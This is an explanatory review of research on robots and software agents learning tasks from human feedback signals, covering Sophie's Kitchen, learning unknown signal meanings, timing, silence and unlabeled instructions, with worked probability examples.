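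The rule does worse when the warning follows a correct action. If Sophie picks up the tray of batter and the teacher sends −1 because Sophie might carry it back to the shelf, Sophie puts the tray down. That prevents the mistake the teacher feared, but it also undoes a useful step. A second −1, for putting the tray down, would make Sophie pick it up again.

### Ninety-seven players on the web

Thomaz put the game online and compared undo with the standard learner. She asked the 97 players to help Sophie learn to bake the cake by sending feedback messages, and they pressed a button to test it when they thought it was ready. The averages were:

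| Measure | Standard learner | With undo | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed rounds | 6.94 | 4.37 | < .001 |
| Failed rounds before the first cake | 6.4 | 3.87 | < .001 |
| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42 | .01 |
| Actions before the first cake | 208.86 | 164.93 | .01 |
| Actions in total | 255.68 | 224.2 | .095 |

The first four differences would also be significant at the 5 per cent level on two-tailed tests. The fall in total actions is not significant on either test. Thomaz attributes this to the large variation between players. The averages suggest another reason: players with undo reached the first cake about 44 actions sooner, but they kept training Sophie for about 59 actions afterwards, compared with 47 for the others, which offset part of the reduction.

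These figures can't be compared with those for the guidance click. The web players who had only rewards needed about 256 actions, fewer than the 368 that players with the click needed in Thomaz's other comparison. So the players or the versions of the game must have differed in some way unrelated to undo or clicking.

The experiment shows that undo is a good response to a negative reward, but it doesn't show that players meant "go back". Even if a player only wanted to mark an action as wrong, Sophie would fail less often by undoing it, because Sophie would spend less time near the disasters. Thomaz didn't ask the web players what they meant.

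Thomaz gave "no" a different meaning on the robot Leonardo than on Sophie, which takes it to mean "go back". After Leonardo demonstrates a task it has learned, it leans forward with its ears perked and waits for the teacher's verdict. "Good" ends the task. After a "no", Leonardo expects the teacher to lead it on from there through whatever is missing, and it stores its own actions and the requested ones together as a new example. Thomaz thinks a robot will probably need both responses to "no", but neither system has a way to choose between them.

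Undo also doesn't change how the robot handles positive rewards, although most rewards in the first experiment were positive, including the clearest hints. When a person gives a +1 to mean "now the bowl", the robot, Sophie, still credits it to the turn that brought her to the shelf.

### Learning the task and the signals together

A designer can leave the learner to work out what a signal means. *An intriguing AI paradigm* (Grizou, 2019) compares this to learning chess from someone who speaks only French when you know neither the game nor the language. Learning the task requires understanding the teacher, and vice versa. The problem is solvable because the teacher has one goal in mind and always uses the same signal to mean the same thing, so the signals look consistent only if the learner has guessed the task correctly.

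*Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models* (Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer, 2011) describes a learner that starts with a few known signs and works out new ones while learning a task from a noisy teacher whose way of giving feedback it does not know. Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer (2013) removed the known signs. Their robot had to find out which arrangement of cubes a person had in mind. The person could use any word for "correct" and any other for "incorrect", even "dog" and "cat". They tested the method in simulation with recorded words and found that once the robot had identified one task, it learned the next much faster because it could label the old signals.

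In 2014, Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, set out the calculation. For each possible task, the learner asks how probable the teacher's signals would be if that were the goal:

P(task | signals) ∝ P(task) × P(e₁ | s₁, a₁, task) × P(e₂ | s₂, a₂, task) × …

Here e₁ is the signal the learner received after action a₁ in state s₁. The task determines whether the action was right, and the learner's current estimate of the code determines how likely the signal is for a right or a wrong action. Since the learner doesn't know the code, it builds a separate one for each possible task. It then checks each code by leaving out one signal at a time and seeing how well the others predict it. The code for the true task should predict best.

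Their smallest example shows how this can fail. A learner moves through a T-shaped maze, and the teacher wants it to reach one particular end of the bar, left or right. The teacher sends one signal for correct moves and another for incorrect ones, but the learner is told neither the goal nor which signal is which. If it moves only along the bar, it gets signal X for every move left and signal Y for every move right. Either the goal is on the left and X means "correct", or the goal is on the right and X means "incorrect". Both readings fit every signal, and more moves along the bar can't show which one is right.

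The learner can resolve the ambiguity by moving up and down the stem. Up is correct and down is incorrect whichever end the teacher wants, so the teacher's responses to these moves reveal the code. Responses to moves along the bar then reveal the goal. Grizou and colleagues therefore had their learner choose actions that would reduce its uncertainty about the task and the code together. On a five-by-five grid with 25 possible goals, this learner identified the first goal sooner than one that reduced its uncertainty about the task alone. A learner that pursued its current best guess rarely identified the goal.

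They also tried the method on recordings of the brain signals that occur when a person notices a mistake. Researchers usually calibrate first, recording several hundred labelled examples before the person can control anything. In their simulations, the first goal their method settled on was always right, while systems calibrated on 200 to 400 examples got the first goal right between 23 and 76 per cent of the time, depending on signal quality and the length of calibration. With poor artificial signals, which a trained classifier could tell apart less than 60 per cent of the time, 500 steps were not enough to identify one goal.

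### Does a press mean "good" or "do this next"?

In these experiments the learner has to work out which signal means "correct", but it already knows that every signal is feedback on the action just taken. The same calculation can also handle uncertainty about whether a signal is feedback, if the learner compares different ways the teacher might use the signals.

Suppose the household robot is at the table with a cup and a magazine. It picks up one object, puts it back, and then holds its gripper beside the object it will try next. The teacher has a single button and wants the robot to take either the cup or the magazine. Some teachers press the button to say "good" about the object the robot has just handled. Others press it to say "do this next" about the object beside the gripper. There are four combinations of wanted object and button meaning, each with a probability of .25 at the start.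 Grizou and colleagues assumed that teachers make a mistake one time in ten, so suppose the teacher presses nine times in ten when the object the button refers to is the right one, and one time in ten when it isn't.

The robot has just handled the magazine and its gripper is beside the cup when the teacher presses. The robot then handles the cup and moves its gripper back beside it instead of beside the magazine, and the teacher presses again.

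| The teacher wants | A press means | At the start | After the first press | After the second press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | "Good" | .25 | .05 | .09 |
| Cup | "Do this next" | .25 | .45 | .81 |
| Magazine | "Good" | .25 | .45 | .09 |
| Magazine | "Do this next" | .25 | .05 | .01 |

After the first press, "good, I want the magazine" and "now take the cup" are equally likely. They would stay equally likely if the robot kept alternating between the two objects, as on the bar of the T, because both predict a press whenever the gripper moves from the magazine to the cup and silence when it moves back. The second press resolves the ambiguity because the robot has just handled the cup and is about to handle it again, so a press favours the cup whether the teacher is judging the last action or asking for the next one. If the teacher wants the cup, the first press must have been about the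 next action. Silence at the second moment would have pointed just as strongly to a teacher who wants the magazine and presses to mean "good".

A learner may know neither the person's goal nor whether they habitually use reward as guidance or feedback. To learn the goal, it needs moments when both readings of a reward point to the same action, and to learn the habit, it needs moments when they point to different actions. It can get both kinds by occasionally repeating an action.

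The example works only because the gripper shows what the robot will do next. Without that signal, a teacher who wants the cup might press at any free moment to urge the robot towards it, and the press would be equally likely whatever the robot planned to do next. The learner might then recognise the press as a hint without learning what the teacher wanted. The +1 that Sophie receives on arriving at the shelf has this problem, because even if Sophie correctly classified it as guidance, it would not know to pick up the bowl.

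Other conditions are also hard to meet. The learner needs a list of possible goals, which is short for 25 squares but not obvious for a kitchen with 10,000 states. The teacher also has to use one code throughout. Grizou and colleagues warn that people may change their signals when they think the robot doesn't understand, and many of Sophie's first players did stop giving object rewards. Most teachers don't have a single habit either, since Thomaz's players mixed judgements and hints in the same session. The learner then needs further clues to classify each press separately.

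### Timing, context and tone

Suppose a quarter of a teacher's presses are hints, spread evenly over the pause between two actions. The rest are feedback, spread evenly between .2 and .8 seconds after an action ends, the window that Knox and colleagues used for Nexi. If the pause lasts two seconds, a press after half a second has a 9 per cent chance of being a hint, and a press after 1.5 seconds is certain to be one. If the pause lasts only .8 seconds, every press within the window has a 20 per cent chance of being a hint, close to the 25 per cent for presses overall. Timing is therefore little help unless the learner pauses well beyond the feedback window.

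Even with long pauses, a learner can be certain about a signal at 1.5 seconds only if it assumes that nobody reacts later than 0.8 seconds. In GUIDE, Zhang and colleagues had to shift ratings back by one or two seconds, so a slow judgement at 1.5 seconds is quite possible. Speech is no easier to time, because the people Kim and colleagues recorded talked before the robot had finished acting.

Context can be a stronger clue. At the beginning of a round, Sophie has done nothing that a player could judge, so a reward is probably a hint, unless it is late praise for the cake just finished. A click on an object that Sophie hasn't touched is also more likely to be about the next action. Thomaz and colleagues used this reasoning to find the hints in their log, and a learner could apply it to each click as it arrives. Context can't separate guidance from feedback when the next right action repeats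 the last one, but confusing them then does little harm.

Tone of voice might help a learner tell guidance from feedback if people sound different when they give each. Knierim and colleagues didn't compare the two, so their recordings don't show whether a learner could rely on tone.

Vollmer, Grizou and colleagues write in *Studying the Co-Construction of Interaction Protocols in Collaborative Tasks with Humans* that robots still cannot understand unknown feedback or guidance signals, or work out from timing and context what those signals refer to. People can do this, but slowly. Flowers Team's *Architect Builder Problem* describes a game where two people had to give meaning to each other's messages while doing a task together. The pairs who succeeded needed about 20 minutes to agree on a code, and they always ended up with positive and negative signals, as in the children's game of hot and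 cold.

That result seems at odds with Sophie's Kitchen, where players were given a positive and negative signal and tried to use it to give directions. Perhaps people agree more easily on a code for "right" and "wrong" because it needs only two meanings, even if they would like to say more. "Warmer" also combines some feedback with some guidance, because it means both that the last step was good and that the searcher should keep going.

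### What silence means after a hint

Silence is ambiguous too. Cederborg and colleagues could not establish whether silence means approval. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin and colleagues (2016) instead had the learner estimate how often each trainer stays silent after a right action and how often after a wrong one.

A trainer who praises nearly every right action and seldom punishes wrong ones might stay silent after 10 per cent of right actions and 80 per cent of wrong ones. If the learner thought an action equally likely to be right or wrong, silence from this trainer raises the probability that it was wrong to .8 / (.8 + .1), or 89 per cent. When a trainer seldom praises but punishes nearly every wrong action, silence suggests the action was right.

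An early reward can make this reasoning go wrong. In one example, the teacher sends +1 as Sophie arrives at the shelf. Sophie happens to pick up the bowl, and the teacher does nothing because they have already pressed. A learner that has correctly identified its teacher as generous with praise attributes the +1 to the turn toward the shelf and treats the silence as evidence against picking up the bowl. It ends up 89 per cent sure that the action the teacher asked for was wrong. A learner that allowed for hints could interpret the reward and the silence differently, because we would expect a teacher who gave the reward early to press before the action and stay silent after it.

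### Instructions whose meaning the robot doesn't know

Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2019), in *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions*, study the opposite problem, in which the robot knows that a gesture is an instruction but not which action it stands for. For example, a teacher might point left at a junction, and the robot has to learn that this means "turn left".

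The robot keeps a preference for each action in each state, and another for each action under each gesture. If the teacher approves of an action, the action's preference in that state rises by 0.1, and so does its preference under the gesture the teacher has used there. The robot also keeps track of which gesture it has seen most often in each state, so the teacher needn't repeat an instruction and one wrong gesture doesn't erase the earlier ones.

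Suppose the robot has four possible actions and the teacher has approved of turning left ten times at a junction where the gesture was "point left". Its preference for turning left under that gesture is now 1 and the others are 0. The program converts preferences into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total, which gives .475 for turning left and .175 for each of the others. Najar and colleagues measure the robot's confidence as the gap between the two most likely actions, here .30. At any junction the robot has never seen, its experience of the place gives a confidence of 0, so when the teacher points left, it relies on what it learned about the gesture at the first junction and turns left.

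Najar and colleagues report that in simulation and on a real robot, such instructions sped up learning, and the teacher had to give fewer signals. The method can go wrong when a maze has several equally good routes. The robot learns what a gesture means from which actions work, so if it prefers a different route from the teacher's, it may attach the gesture to the wrong action.

This solves the problem of the bowl, because each gesture can come to stand for one action. But the robot still doesn't learn to tell instructions from feedback, because the designers fix a set of instruction gestures in advance and the robot treats any of them as an instruction. Cederborg and Oudeyer (2015), in *A social learning formalism*, take a broader view, in which the learner's job is to work out what the teacher wants.

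*Learning to Guide and to Be Guided in the Architect-Builder Problem* replaces the human teacher with a program that is given the goal but can only send messages. A second program can act but gets no reward, and the two have to develop a shared code as they learn the task. This setup can be used to study how codes arise, but the programs may end up with a code that no person would use. In a 2023 talk, *Aiming for internal consistency, the 4th pillar of interactive learning*, Grizou still described learning from signals of unknown meaning as not fully explored.

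### Sorting a teacher's remarks

Words carry more of the missing information than a button press, since a remark can name an object or reveal by its tense whether it is about the past. Here are some things a teacher might say as Sophie arrives at the shelf:

| Remark | Judges the turn? | Says what to do next? |
|---|---|---|
| "That was the right way to go" | Yes | No |
| "Now take the bowl" | No | Yes, and names the action |
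| "No, back to the table" | Yes | Yes, and names the action |
| "Not the eggs" | No | Only what to avoid |
| "Good" | Perhaps | Perhaps |

The third remark needs two labels, so a program that gives each remark only one would lose half of it. The judgement should change the value of the turn, and the instruction should go to action selection. The fourth steers Sophie away from an object, which Thomaz's guidance click couldn't do.

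*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, by Sumers, Ho and colleagues, describes a program that learns from free-form speech without this sorting and without assuming that teachers speak in commands. The program measures how positive or negative each remark is about each feature of the situation, and from many remarks it estimates which features the teacher values. "Not the eggs" would count against the eggs whether the teacher says it before Sophie touches them or after. But Sophie can't learn when to pick up the bowl from knowing that the teacher likes it, and in a 28-step recipe most of what she has to learn is the order.

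A language model could label remarks like those in the table as judgements or instructions and send each kind to a different part of the learner. Recent robot systems that put a language model between the person and the robot do not have to make this distinction. In *SHRIMP* and *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning*, people comment on a plan before the robot moves, so every remark is about future actions. The replanning study counted the model's mistakes in carrying out instructions but did not measure how well it separates instructions from judgements.

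Labels also need definitions that separate guidance from feedback. *Teaching is a Process* classes praise for a past action and praise meant to encourage the next one as evaluative feedback. A language model that sorted remarks by this definition would give "good" the same label whether the teacher was praising the turn or urging Sophie towards the bowl, and the learner would still have to decide which action to credit. For a one-word remark, the model has little more to go on than a learner with a button does: when the teacher spoke, what the robot had just done, and what the teacher could see it was about to do.
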